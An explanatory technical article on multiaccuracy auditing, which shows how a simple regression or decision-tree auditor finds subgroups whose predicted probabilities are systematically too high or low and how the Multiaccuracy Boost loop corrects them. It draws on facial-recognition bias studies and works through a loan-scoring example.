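# Auditing a classifier for subgroup errors with a simple learner, and correcting what it finds

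## Subgroup errors that overall accuracy does not show

Multiaccuracy auditing finds groups of people about whom a predictive model is systematically wrong, and corrects the model's predictions about them. It applies to models that answer yes-or-no questions about people, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan, whether a chest X-ray shows disease, or whether the face in a photograph is a woman's. The answer is often a probability. A second, much simpler learning algorithm, called the auditor, receives examples with known answers and searches for a pattern in the model's errors. The method uses any pattern the auditor finds to correct the model's outputs, then repeats the search on the corrected outputs until the auditor finds nothing more.

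The method needs no access to the inside of the model. *Multiaccuracy* (Kim, Ghorbani and Zou, 2018) considers a customer of a prediction service who can submit a case and see the answer, but not how the service produced it. Retraining the model on more data about a group it fails may be impractical, because such data are often scarce and the vendor may have little incentive to retrain. The customer can still collect a modest number of cases with known outcomes and use them to correct the service's answers as they come in.

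Overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether a model needs correcting for subgroup errors, because each group counts only in proportion to its size. If a model misclassifies 40 percent of a group that makes up 5 percent of the population, those mistakes add two percentage points to the overall error rate.

The best-known measurement of this effect is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested three commercial services that guess a person's gender from a photograph, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. Existing collections of test photographs showed mostly lighter-skinned people, so Buolamwini and Gebru assembled a new one from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three Nordic countries. The services classified between 87.9 and 93.7 percent of these portraits correctly. Their error rates were at most 0.8 percent for lighter-skinned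 men and between 20.8 and 34.7 percent for darker-skinned women. IBM's service had the widest gap between its best and worst served groups, at 34.4 percentage points. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3 percent of the people in the portraits but well over half of the mistakes. Poor photographs do not fully explain this, because the South African portraits had a resolution comparable to the European ones, and all of Microsoft's mistakes on the South African portraits were on darker-skinned women.

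Those tests date from 2017, but newer systems show similar gaps. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied a chest X-ray model that diagnoses several conditions as well as board-certified radiologists do. It wrongly classified women and Black patients as healthy more often than others, and Black women more often still. In Britain, the National Physical Laboratory (2025) tested the software police use to search some 19 million custody photographs. When the right person was in the database, the software returned a match in over 99 percent of searches, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). But the false match rate was 0.04 percent for white subjects, 4 percent for Asian subjects and 5.5 percent for Black subjects, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial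 Recognition Bias Claims*. Among Black subjects, the rate was 0.4 percent for men and 9.9 percent for women. The Home Office has since bought a replacement. In the United States, *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reports that demographic gaps also persist in the National Institute of Standards and Technology's latest face recognition tests.

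### Why a fixed list of groups is not enough

A check of the police software by race alone would have found the 5.5 percent and missed the 9.9 percent. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which checking one attribute at a time finds nothing. Half of a population is black and half white, half is male and half female, and the two attributes are independent, so each of the four combinations makes up a quarter. A classifier accepts all the black men and white women and nobody else.

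| Share accepted | Men | Women | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| All | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The classifier accepts 50 percent of applicants of each race and each gender, yet it rejects every black woman and every white man. Kearns and colleagues compare acceptance rates here, but prediction errors can cancel in the same way. Suppose that half the people in each of the four cells would repay a loan. Accepting all the black men then overstates their repayment rate by 0.5, and rejecting all the black women understates theirs by 0.5. The average error is zero for black applicants, and also for white applicants, men and women. A designer who knew which groups an inspector would check could build such a classifier on purpose. Kim and colleagues' method allows for this because it assumes nothing about how the original model was made or whether its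 maker acted in good faith.

Adding the four combinations to the list fixes this example, but the list soon becomes unmanageable because the number of combinations doubles with each yes-or-no attribute. Twenty attributes already give more than a million. The main obstacle is the work of checking so many groups one by one, rather than the amount of data required. Kearns and colleagues point out that the sample needed to estimate all these group averages at once grows only in proportion to the number of attributes.

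A list also contains only the groups that somebody thought of and recorded. CelebA, a standard collection of more than 200,000 face photographs, has no labels for race, so Kim and colleagues could not compute error rates by race on it, though they wanted to. The people a model treats badly may also not match any recorded group. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) describes a lender whose algorithm distinguishes good risks from bad ones everywhere except in one financially disadvantaged community, where it gives every applicant the same low score. If that score equals the community's average repayment rate, it will pass a check of the community as a whole. The score harms the members who would have repaid, and no list of protected groups includes them as a separate group.

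### Why nobody can demand accuracy on every subset

No imperfect classifier can be correct, on average, in every subset of the population. As Kearns and colleagues observe, the people whom a classifier gets wrong are a subset, and its error rate on that subset is 100 percent. Anyone can pick out such a subset after the fact for any imperfect classifier, so finding one proves nothing about how the classifier treats people.

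Hébert-Johnson and colleagues use a weather example to make the same point, that it is unreasonable to hold a forecast to account for a group that only the outcome defines. A forecaster predicts, a year ahead, the chance of rain on each of ten winter days in two cities, giving 80 percent for city A and 20 percent for city B. It rains on eight days in A and two in B, so the forecast is as good as one made a year ahead can be. The mayor of A complains that her sunny days were just as sunny as B's but were given a much higher chance of rain. She is right about the numbers, but nobody could have told her sunny days from her rainy ones a year in advance.

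When a group of borrowers repays more or less often than predicted, the model may have neglected that group, or the group may just have had good or bad luck. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues distinguish the two cases by asking whether a computation of limited complexity could have picked out the group beforehand from the information in people's files. They require the predictions to be right only for groups that could have been picked out this way.

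A subgroup that passes this test is an identifiable subgroup, and which subgroups pass depends on the computations allowed. In the version of their paper published a year later, Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2019) give the example of decision trees that use at most four questions about a person. These trees can identify black women, and also black women with two further characteristics, such as an age bracket and a type of employment. The groups may overlap, and many will not involve race, gender or any other legally protected category. Deeper trees identify more groups, which makes the audit stricter, until the search starts to pick up chance patterns in the sample.

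This compromise has a price. An error that follows a pattern too complicated for the allowed computations goes unnoticed, however many people it affects.

### Definitions

A *predictor* is a function f that gives each person x a score f(x) between 0 and 1. Rounding the score at 1/2 turns the predictor into a classifier. The outcome y is 1 if the predicted event happens and 0 otherwise. The *residual* is the prediction minus the outcome, f(x) − y, so a positive residual means that the prediction was too high.

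One person's residual is very little evidence about a predictor. An applicant with a score of 0.30 has a residual of −0.70 if they repay and +0.30 if they default, and a good predictor will produce many of both. An audit therefore averages residuals over many people in the *audit set*, which consists of labeled examples separate from the predictor's training data. (Kim and colleagues call this validation data.) The results apply to the population that the audit set represents. The audit set need not resemble the training data, and its makers may deliberately include more people from groups that earlier data neglected.

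The *test class* C is the set of functions the auditor can search, for example all small decision trees. Each test c in the class assigns every person a number between −1 and 1. The auditor can check whether a group's scores are too high with a test that is 1 on the group and 0 on everyone else, or whether they are too low by using −1 instead of 1. Values in between let a test give people different weights, as a linear formula in age and income would.

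*Multiaccuracy* is the condition that no test in the class goes together with the residual by more than a small tolerance α:

E[c(x)(f(x) − y)] ≤ α for every c in C.

Here E is the average over the population. The product inside the brackets is positive for a person when the test and the residual have the same sign, so a large average means that the test predicts the direction of the predictor's errors. For a test that is 1 on a group and 0 elsewhere, the average equals the group's share of the population, written γ, times the average residual within the group. A bias in a small group therefore shifts the average less than an equal bias in a large one.

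The formula limits the average only from above. Kim and colleagues limit it from below as well. In the 2018 version of their paper, they include both each group's test and its negative in the class. In the 2019 version, they take the absolute value of the average. The two conditions are the same for a class that contains the negative of each of its tests.

### A running example

A lender uses a predictor to score 1,000 loan applicants. The predictor gives each of the 100 applicants in a subgroup S a score of 0.30, although half of them repay. It gives each of the other 900 a score of 0.4222, and 40 percent of them repay.

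| | Applicants | Score | Share who repay | Average residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup S | 100 | 0.30 | 0.50 | −0.20 |
| Everyone else | 900 | 0.4222 | 0.40 | +0.0222 |
| All | 1,000 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0 |

The overall average is exactly right, since 410 applicants repay and the scores add up to 410. But the scores are 0.20 too low for members of S and slightly too high for everyone else. These errors cancel out, so a lender who looked only at the total would not see them.

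A test that is −1 on S and 0 elsewhere scores 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02, because S is a tenth of the population and its average residual is −0.20. An audit with tolerance α = 0.01 therefore flags the predictor, but an audit with α = 0.05 does not. Even a test that is −1 on S and +1 on everybody else scores too low for the second audit. It gains another 0.02 from the small overestimate among the other 900, but the total of 0.04 is still below 0.05.

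Whether the predictor passes depends just as much on the test class. Suppose S consists of 50 men and 50 women, the other 900 applicants are also half men and half women, and repayment does not depend on sex either within S or among the others. If the class contains only tests that sort people by sex, each test scores exactly zero, and the predictor passes at any tolerance.

In the same example, a class of all possible tests would reject even a good predictor. Suppose a better predictor gives 0.50 to the members of S and 0.40 to everyone else, and nothing else in the files helps to predict who will repay, so there is nothing left to correct. But if no two applicants have identical files, some function of the file equals +1 on the people who default and −1 on those who repay. This test scores 0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.48, or about 0.48, far above either tolerance. To pass, a predictor would have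 to predict every outcome correctly, and Kim and colleagues note that nobody can learn that much from a small sample.

### Origins

The mathematics is older than its use on predictions about people. *Regularity, Boosting, and Efficiently Simulating Every High-Entropy Distribution* (Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan, 2009) proved a theorem in complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires. For any function g with values between 0 and 1, however complicated, and any family of tests, there is a simpler function h, called a "simulator", built from a limited number of the tests. No test in the family correlates with the difference between g and h by more than a chosen ε. With g as the outcome and h as the predictor, this is multiaccuracy in its absolute-value form. Trevisan and colleagues stress that h may differ from g on many inputs. The theorem guarantees only that the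 tests cannot be used to distinguish the inputs on which h is too high from those on which it is too low.

They used the theorem to unify several known results about large graphs and hard computational problems. One of their two proofs builds h step by step, as in boosting, a technique that combines many weak rules into a strong one. The correction loop in the later audits is based on this proof. The theorem is still used in its original field. In *Supersimulators*, Dwork and Tankala (2025) call it a landmark and extend it to simulators that pass tests larger than themselves.

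Two research groups independently applied similar ideas to fairness in 2017. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues defined multiaccuracy for predictions about people, along with a stricter condition called multicalibration. Multicalibration requires that about 30 percent of the people with a score of 0.30 in every identifiable subgroup have the outcome, and likewise for every other score. Kearns and colleagues audited for equal acceptance rates and equal false positive rates across subgroups, rather than for accurate scores. They describe a 2016 audit by Zhang and Neill as their closest predecessor. That audit tried to search all possible subgroups, which Kearns and colleagues thought risked mistaking chance for discrimination.

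Michael Kim, who co-wrote the multicalibration paper, then worked with Ghorbani and Zou on a version that could be applied to an existing model. Their auditor used ordinary regression methods (ridge regression and small decision trees), and they changed the correction step to protect groups that the original model already served well. They tested it on data that included the parliamentary portraits from Gender Shades, without giving the auditor anyone's skin color.

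## How a simple learner finds a biased subgroup

The auditor fits an ordinary regression to the model's errors. For a lender's model that predicts who will repay, the auditor uses each applicant's file to predict the residual, the difference between the actual outcome and the model's score. If a small decision tree or a linear formula can predict the residual, the errors follow a pattern, and the model needs correcting for applicants who fit that pattern.

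### One audit, step by step

An audit has four steps:

1. Run every person in the audit set through the predictor and record the score f(x).
2. Subtract the outcome from the score to get the residual, f(x) − y.
3. Fit a simple regression model, h, that predicts the residual from the person's features.
4. On labeled examples left out of step 3, average the product h(x)(f(x) − y) and compare the result with α.

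If the average exceeds α, the predictor fails the audit, and h describes where it errs and in which direction. Step 4 needs fresh examples because the regression fits its own examples as closely as it can, including patterns that arose by chance. When labeled examples are scarce, both steps can use the same ones through cross-validation. *Package ‘mcboost’* (Pfisterer, 2024) documents free software for the method. Its cross-validated auditors divide the data into three parts by default, fit h on two and predict the residuals in the third, taking each part in turn.

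Kim and colleagues let the auditor be any algorithm that takes labeled examples and returns a function with values between −1 and 1. Passing an audit is a weaker condition than multiaccuracy, because the audit checks only the function that the learner returned, while multiaccuracy covers every function in the class. A poor learner may return a function that exposes no errors even though the class contains one that would.

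Ordinary least-squares regression suits the job because of a short piece of algebra. Write r for the residual and E for the average:

E[(h − r)²] = E[r²] − 2E[h·r] + E[h²].

The first term on the right does not depend on h, so the regression can reduce its error only by making E[h·r] large compared with the size of h. Step 4 measures E[h·r].

### A one-split tree on the lender's data

In the running example, the lender's scores are 0.20 too low for the 100 members of S and 0.0222 too high for the other 900 applicants. Suppose the files contain two yes-or-no fields, one that records sex and one that is "yes" for exactly the members of S, and the auditor isn't told which of them matters.

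A regression tree with one split tries both fields and predicts the mean residual on each side. Splitting by sex gives a mean of zero for both men and women, so it explains none of the variation in the residuals. The other field gives −0.20 for S and +0.0222 for everyone else, so the tree splits on it. This split accounts for less than 2 percent of the variation. Nearly all the rest comes from individual luck, because even a perfect forecaster could not know which half of S would repay. The audit still detects the bias because luck averages out over a group, leaving the bias visible in the mean residual.

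The average of h(x)(f(x) − y) is now 0.10 × 0.20² + 0.90 × 0.0222², or about 0.0044. That is below the tolerance of 0.01, although a test equal to −1 on S and 0 elsewhere scored 0.02 on the same data. The average is lower only because the tree's predictions are small, whereas the tests in the definition of multiaccuracy can be as large as 1 in absolute value. Dividing h by 0.20 makes it −1 on S and about +0.11 elsewhere, and raises the average to 0.022. Whether the average exceeds a given tolerance therefore depends on the scale of h.

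For step 4, the lender takes another 1,000 applicants, again with 100 members of S. This time 48 members of S and 365 of the others repay. The scores in S are 0.30 each and add up to 30, which is 18 too low. The other scores are 0.4222 each and add up to 380, which is 15 too high. The rescaled test gets (18 + 0.11 × 15) / 1,000, or about 0.020. The pattern holds for these new applicants, and the predictor fails the audit at α = 0.01.

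### What each learner can express

The most direct auditor computes the average residual in each group on a list. It can detect a bias in any listed group, however oddly defined, and in principle it searches the whole test class, but its running time grows with the length of the list. Kim and colleagues call this the naive approach and note that an efficient learning algorithm for the same class is faster.

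Ridge regression is one such algorithm. It fits a weighted sum of the features and penalizes large weights, which keeps the formula from fitting noise when there are many features and few examples. It can express a residual that rises steadily with age, or one that depends a little on each of fifty features. It is also the default auditor in Pfisterer's software.

A weighted sum cannot fully express a combination of features. Suppose race and gender divide a population into four equal groups, and a predictor scores black women 0.20 too low and everyone else correctly. The best linear fit predicts errors of −0.15 for black women, −0.05 for black men and white women, and +0.05 for white men. It detects the problem but attributes some of the error to people whose scores were correct. A linear auditor does worse on the classifier that accepts only black men and white women. That classifier's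 average errors of +0.5 and −0.5 form a checkerboard, so the best linear fit is zero everywhere. The classifier passes the audit unless someone adds a column for the combination of race and gender.

Decision trees naturally handle combinations of traits. A tree of depth 5 applies up to five yes-or-no tests to each person, which divides the population into at most 32 groups, such as women over 50 who work part-time in a certain trade. Kim and colleagues used such trees to audit a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Their audit set had 3,017 people, or about 94 per group if there are 32 groups. Trees are worse than linear formulas at representing steady trends, which they approximate with a few steps, and five tests are too few to add up many small influences.

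The usual way of growing a tree adds a further limit, because the algorithm chooses one question at a time, each for its immediate benefit. In the checkerboard example, asking about race or gender alone has no immediate benefit, so the algorithm may stop at the first step, even though a tree with two levels of questions would describe the pattern exactly. A single tree also divides people into groups that do not overlap. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) notes that it will therefore find at most one of two overlapping problem groups. An auditor that runs again after each correction can find the other group in a later round.

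### Searching above and below one half

In each round, Kim and colleagues run the auditor separately on everybody, on the people the original model scored at 1/2 or below, and on the people it scored above 1/2. They then act on the largest of the three results. Dividing people this way requires only the model's scores.

An auditor may search predictions above 1/2 separately from the rest, partly because a model may wrongly predict "yes" and wrongly predict "no" for different reasons. The residual, which is the prediction minus the outcome, is positive for every misclassified person above 1/2, because the event did not happen, and negative for every misclassified person at or below 1/2, because it did. Searching only one side therefore lets the auditor concentrate on one type of mistake.

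Searching the sides separately also prevents errors from canceling. Suppose a lender's model is overconfident about self-employed applicants. Half of them get a score of 0.80, and 60 percent of that half repay. The other half get a score of 0.20, and 40 percent of them repay. The average residual is +0.20 in the first half and −0.20 in the second, so it is zero for the self-employed as a whole, and a test for self-employment detects no error. Among applicants scored above 1/2, the same test shows that scores for the self-employed are 0.20 too high on average.

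The original model's scores determine who is on each side, and these assignments stay fixed even if later corrections move someone's score across 1/2. This helps protect groups that the model already classified well. In the running example, the extra searches change nothing because all the lender's scores are below 1/2.

Implementations differ in how they average the residuals. Kim and colleagues set the residual to zero outside the side they are searching and average over the whole population, so errors on a side with few people have little effect on the average. Pfisterer's software by default averages only over the side being searched. This gives a larger average, which makes the same α stricter. For a side with a fifth of the population, the average is five times as large.

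### Signed residuals and plain errors

Many tools for debugging models also train a decision tree on a model's mistakes, but they discard the sign of the error. Dataiku's *Model error analysis*, a commercial product manual, describes an "Error Tree" that predicts whether the main model is right or wrong. Microsoft's *Assess errors in machine learning models* describes a tree that also separates errors from successes, and shows each group's error rate and its share of all errors. Trees are popular for this purpose because people can read them, as *Detecting algorithmic bias in medical-AI models using trees* (2023) notes in a short review of earlier examples.

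In the running example, an error tree cannot distinguish a biased predictor from a good one. The lender's scores of 0.30 for S and 0.4222 for the rest both round to a predicted default. That prediction is wrong for the 50 percent of S and the 40 percent of the others who repay, so the error tree splits on S and flags it. The best possible scores are 0.50 for S and 0.40 for the rest. Whichever way 0.50 rounds, these scores give the same error rates, so the tree flags S again. But the signed residuals change from −0.20 for S and +0.0222 for the rest to zero for both groups, so a residual audit fails the first predictor and passes the second.

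An error tree can also miss a biased group. If a model gives every member of a group a score of 0.60 and 80 percent of them repay, only 20 percent of the group's classifications are wrong. The tree shows the group as one the model classifies well, although its scores are 0.20 too low.

Slice Finder, a tool by Chung and colleagues, looks for groups with a significantly and substantially higher loss than everyone else. It either trains a decision tree on the misclassified examples or searches more exhaustively through combinations of features. The loss is usually the cross-entropy, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. On census data, a model predicting incomes above $50,000 had a loss of 0.35 overall, 0.49 for people with master's degrees and 0.56 for people with doctorates. The higher losses could mean that the model scored highly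 educated people too high or too low, or only that their incomes were harder to predict. Even a model that gives everyone the correct probability has an average loss of 0.69 on people with a 50 percent chance of the outcome, compared with 0.33 on people with a 90 percent chance.

Slice Finder was tested on how well it finds unpredictable outcomes. To create groups for the tool to find, Chung and colleagues chose slices of the data and flipped each label in them with a probability of 50 percent, which made the outcomes there random. A predictor that correctly gave everyone in those slices a score of 0.50 would pass a residual audit. Its loss there would still be 0.69, however, and Slice Finder would still report the slices.

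Debelak (2026), in *FairTree*, measured how much it matters to lose the sign of the error. FairTree sorts people by a feature such as age, subtracts the overall mean from their residuals, and keeps a running total. If the total gets further from zero than chance would explain, the scores are biased along that feature. A second pass with squared residuals checks for differences in the spread of the errors. Debelak compared FairTree with SliceLine, a faster successor to Slice Finder, which was given the squared error and so could not use the sign. The simulated data imitated an automatic essay grader, with 500 essays by two equally large groups of writers.

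| Simulated problem | FairTree identifies it correctly | SliceLine flags something |
|---|---|---|
| Bias only | 89% | 49% |
| Larger scatter only | 83% | 99% |
| None | 96% | 5% |

SliceLine found nothing at its default threshold, so the table gives its results after tuning. The tuned version also raised a false alarm in 94 percent of samples of 100 cases, but in only 3 percent of samples of 1,000. In another simulation, a grader marked down non-native speakers, a tenth of the writers, by half a point. FairTree detected something in 94 percent of these data sets and SliceLine in 11 percent. Debelak designed FairTree and chose the simulations, and SliceLine would have done better with a threshold tuned to each sample size. But the contrast between bias and scatter follows from the tools' inputs, so it should carry over to real data.

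Tools that search for error groups in images have an uneven record too. In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) tested several on pictures in which they already knew the problem groups, such as land birds photographed over water. For each known group, they took the closest match that a tool had found and counted how many of the match's ten most typical pictures belonged to the known group. With an ordinary neural network, Domino, the best existing tool, averaged 53 percent, and three others averaged 34, 25 and 5 percent. Of all the pictures in Domino's matching groups, though, only 5 percent belonged to the right known group. Konforti and colleagues' own method reached 78 to 83 percent on the ten most typical pictures, but it requires a network that first predicts named concepts, such as the bird's size, and then classifies from those.

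Plain errors are still useful. Debelak treats large scatter as unfair in itself, since a grader may be right about non-native speakers on average and still mark individual essays arbitrarily. A developer who learns where errors are common can look for better features or more data, but to correct a score, the developer needs to know whether it is too high or too low.

The regression can target something other than the plain residual, as long as it keeps the residual's sign. In their face audits, Kim and colleagues fitted ridge regression to the slope of the cross-entropy loss, which is the residual divided by f(x)(1 − f(x)). For a woman whom the model gives a 5 percent chance of being a woman, the residual is −0.95 and the slope is −20. Confident mistakes therefore dominate the fit, so they smoothed values beyond 10 to limit outliers' influence. Among people with the same score, the slope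 still averages zero when the score is right, so the target does not penalize a group for being hard to predict.

### Groups that the data do not name

Kim and colleagues did not give any of their auditors data on race, gender or skin color. An auditor can still find a group defined by these attributes if some function of the remaining features roughly predicts who belongs to it. In the income data, for example, occupation, working hours and marital status are all correlated with sex.

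The running example shows how good the substitute has to be. Suppose the files no longer record membership in S but do record a neighborhood where 80 of the 100 members of S live, along with 100 other applicants. A test that is −1 for this neighborhood and 0 elsewhere gains 80 × 0.20 from the members of S and loses 100 × 0.0222 from the others. Its average over 1,000 applicants is 0.014, which is less than the 0.020 from a direct test of S but still above a tolerance of 0.01. If the neighborhood instead has 50 members of S and 200 others, the average falls to 0.006, and the predictor passes. If people in S are no more likely than anyone else to live there, the average is zero.

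Passing an audit on a substitute group still limits how large the hidden bias can be. No residual is larger than 1 in size, so the scores of the substitute test and the true test can differ by at most the share of people whom the substitute puts in the wrong group. In the first neighborhood, that share is 12 percent (20 missing members and 100 outsiders). The limit is then 0.014 + 0.12, or about 0.13, which is far above the true value of 0.02 and too loose to be reassuring. In *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups*, Bharti, Clemens-Sewall and colleagues (2025) prove upper bounds of this general kind on the true violation and show that correcting a model on substitute groups can considerably reduce the violation for the real ones.

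Public bodies can also lack demographic data. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) describes a tool that inspectors can use in such cases. The tool uses one part of the data to group people into clusters, guided by a chosen measure of bias, and another part to test whether the differences between clusters are statistically significant. It uses clustering rather than regression, but it also finds patterns and tests them on separate data.

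With photographs, the audit depends on how one turns the image into features. Kim and colleagues mostly used an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress an image into a short list of numbers from which it can rebuild the picture. They trained it on CelebA, the same face collection they used for the gender classifier. They also tried the numbers in the classifier's last two layers, expecting these to hold the information most relevant to recognizing gender. The table gives the error rates after correction with each set of features, on the parliamentary portraits and on LFW+a, a larger collection of face photographs.

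| Features given to the auditor | Portraits: darker-skinned women | Portraits: everyone | LFW+a: black women | LFW+a: everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 12.5% | 3.9% | 8.2% | 4.1% |
| Classifier's last layer | 13.6% | 4.3% | 8.8% | 4.9% |
| Classifier's second-to-last layer | 17.0% | 5.1% | 8.8% | 4.5% |

Kim and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. An autoencoder must encode skin color to reconstruct a face. A classifier trained on mostly lighter-skinned faces does not have to, so it may discard information the auditor would use to identify the people the classifier gets wrong.

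The test samples are too small to establish this. The test portraits included only about 88 darker-skinned women, so the three error rates correspond to roughly 11, 12 and 15 mistakes. The gap between 8.2 and 8.8 percent on LFW+a also amounts to about one person, and the autoencoder did worse than both layers on men in that collection. All three sets of features improved greatly on the original classifier, which misclassified 39.8 percent of the darker-skinned women. The firmer argument for the autoencoder is that it needs only images, so a customer can use it without access to the inner layers of someone else's model.

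### Reading the auditor's output

An audit can be useful even to a developer who doesn't plan to correct the model automatically. The developer may know that the model makes mistakes but not whether they fall on particular groups of people, and collecting more training data at random may not help. With a decision tree, the developer can read the problem groups from the branches. In the running example, a branch shows that scores for members of S are 0.20 too low. A linear formula over autoencoder features can't be read this way because the features have no names.

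Kim and colleagues therefore looked at people instead of formulas. The function h gives each person a number whose size estimates how wrong the model's score is. They sorted the test portraits by this size and inspected both ends of the ranking. In the first round, the three portraits with the largest values all showed women, both black and white. Those with the smallest values showed men in suits, which suggests that the classifier treated a suit as strong evidence of a man. When they ran the auditor again after one correction, the portraits with the largest values all showed darker-skinned women. Pfisterer's software computes a similar number for each person, added up over all rounds.

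The order makes sense, since the original classifier misclassified 21.6 percent of the women in the test portraits and only 0.4 percent of the men. The first correction fixed part of this broad problem, and the narrower one then stood out. But the evidence is only a few pictures, and Kim and colleagues described what they saw in them, where someone else might have noticed hair, jewelry or lighting.

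*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) examines how people use tools that find error groups in images. Different users shown the same group of images formed different hypotheses about what was wrong. Even when a description fitted most images in a group, the model did not necessarily fail on other images that fitted it. *Beyond Metadata* (2026), a paper on medical imaging, warns that groups found without patient records may mean nothing to a clinician, and proposes tying the groups to characteristics that a person can interpret.

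Named features can also mislead, because a feature may only be correlated with the cause of the errors. The same kind of correlation lets an auditor find groups it has no labels for. In one of Debelak's simulations, a grader marked down essays on a certain topic, and boys and girls tended to choose different topics. FairTree detected a problem in every data set but named the topic as its only cause in about two thirds of them. Long descriptions are especially suspect. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) describes a search through a language model's failures that found a group defined by two properties with an error rate of 88 percent. Adding a third property raised the rate to 95 percent. The paper treats such groups as candidates and warns that a long combination is not separate evidence that each property in it explains the errors. A developer can check a candidate by collecting new cases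 that fit the description and measuring their average residual.

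## How the predictor is corrected, round by round

When the predictor fails an audit, the audit produces the function h, which is positive where the scores are too high and negative where they are too low. Multiaccuracy Boost, the correction algorithm of Kim and colleagues, lowers scores where h is positive, raises them where h is negative, and then audits the corrected scores the same way.

### The algorithm in full

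The algorithm needs the original predictor f₀, an auditor, a tolerance α, a step size η (the Greek letter eta), and a batch of labeled examples for each round. Before the first round, it uses the original scores to fix the three search regions: everyone, the people with f₀(x) at most 1/2, and the people with f₀(x) above 1/2. Each round then has five steps:

1. Compute the residuals of the current predictor f on a new batch.
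2. Run the auditor once for each region, with the residuals outside that region set to zero. This gives three functions.
3. For each function h, average the product of h and the residuals, and keep the function with the largest average.
4. If that average is at most α, stop and return f.
5. Otherwise, update the score of every person in the chosen region by multiplying the odds by exp(−ηh(x)):

new f(x) / (1 − new f(x)) = exp(−ηh(x)) × f(x) / (1 − f(x)).

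People outside the chosen region keep their scores for that round.

The auditor gets a new batch each round so that it doesn't search examples that earlier corrections were fitted to. When labels are scarce, Kim and colleagues suggest putting all the examples in one batch and adding noise to limit overfitting. *Multigroup Robustness* (2024) uses a similar loop but audits the whole dataset in every round, because its goal is multiaccuracy on that dataset itself.

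Kim and colleagues' version fits h and measures its average on the same batch. *Multicalibration Boosting* (Ye and Li, 2026) describes a more general loop that fits h on one set of examples and measures it on another. This loop also divides the average by the root-mean-square size of h, so that doubling h no longer doubles the result. In the lender example, the test that is −1 on S scores 0.02 before this division and 0.02/√0.10, or about 0.063, after it. The division raises the scores of small groups relative to those of larger ones. The same bias of 0.20 in 1 percent of the population would score 0.002 before the division, a tenth of the score for S, and 0.02 after it, almost a third of the score for S.

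### Why the update works on odds

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a score of 0.30 corresponds to odds of 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43. Adding a correction to a score can push it outside the range from 0 to 1, as in 0.95 + 0.10 = 1.05. Odds can be any positive number, so multiplying them by a positive factor always gives odds that convert back to a valid score. The multiplication also moves scores near 0 or 1 less than scores in the middle. With h = −1 and η = 0.1, the factor is 1.105, which raises a score of 0.50 to 0.525 but a score of 0.99 only to 0.991.

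Adjusting the odds also treats the two outcomes alike. Multiplying the odds of repayment by 1.105 divides the odds of default by 1.105, so the result is the same whichever outcome the lender codes as 1. If the factor applied to the score itself, the coding would change the result. Multiplying a 0.30 chance of repayment by 1.105 gives 0.332, but dividing the 0.70 chance of default by 1.105 gives 0.633, which leaves a 0.367 chance of repayment.

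The odds are also closely connected to the cross-entropy loss. Let z be the logarithm of the odds. The update subtracts ηh(x) from z, because taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition. One person's loss is log(1 + e^z) − yz, and its slope with respect to z is e^z/(1 + e^z) − y, which equals the residual f(x) − y. Subtracting a small multiple of each person's residual from z would therefore lower the loss. A new applicant's residual is unknown because the outcome hasn't happened yet, but h predicts it from the file. Each sufficiently small correction lowers the average loss, which Kim and colleagues use to prove that the loop ends.

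The update has no effect on a score of exactly 0 or 1, because its odds are zero or infinite. A customer whose service answers only "yes" or "no" would first have to replace the answers with less extreme scores, such as 0.95 and 0.05.

### The lender's scores, round by round

Suppose the lender's auditor goes through a list of four tests. Two are 0 outside S, and on S one is +1 and the other is −1. The remaining two are 0 on S, and on the other 900 applicants one is +1 and the other is −1. The tolerance is 0.01, the step size is 0.1, and each batch matches the population perfectly. The division into regions makes no difference here.

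| Round | Largest finding | Score in S afterwards | Score of the others afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0.300 | 0.422 |
| 1 | S too low (0.020) | 0.321 | 0.422 |
| 2 | Others too high (0.020) | 0.321 | 0.398 |
| 3 | S too low (0.018) | 0.344 | 0.398 |
| 4 | S too low (0.016) | 0.366 | 0.398 |
| 5 | S too low (0.013) | 0.390 | 0.398 |
| 6 | S too low (0.011) | 0.414 | 0.398 |
| 7 | S too low (0.009): stop | 0.414 | 0.398 |

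S needs five corrections and the others need one. The two groups start almost level because S has a larger bias but fewer members than the others.

The scores in S are still 0.086 too low when the loop stops, because a tolerance of α = 0.01 allows a bias of up to 0.10 in a tenth of the population. A lender who wants the average score in S to be within 0.02 of the truth needs α = 0.002, which takes three more rounds.

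The result also depends on the list of tests. After round 6, the scores of both groups are slightly too low on average. A test that is −1 for everybody adds the two shortfalls together and reaches 0.0104, so an auditor with this test on its list would continue.

### Choosing the step size

Corrections add up in log-odds, so one round with η = 0.5 has the same effect as five rounds with η = 0.1. It raises S from 0.30 to 0.414, but the same step lowers the other 900 from 0.4222 to 0.307, which is much too low. The next audit detects this with a value of 0.084, and the correction returns their scores to 0.4222, which is too high. The loop then alternates between these two scores and never stops.

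In their proof, Kim and colleagues set η to α/4, which is 0.0025 here. With such small steps, the scores cannot overshoot by much, but the lender needs 196 rounds, 177 for S and 19 for the others.

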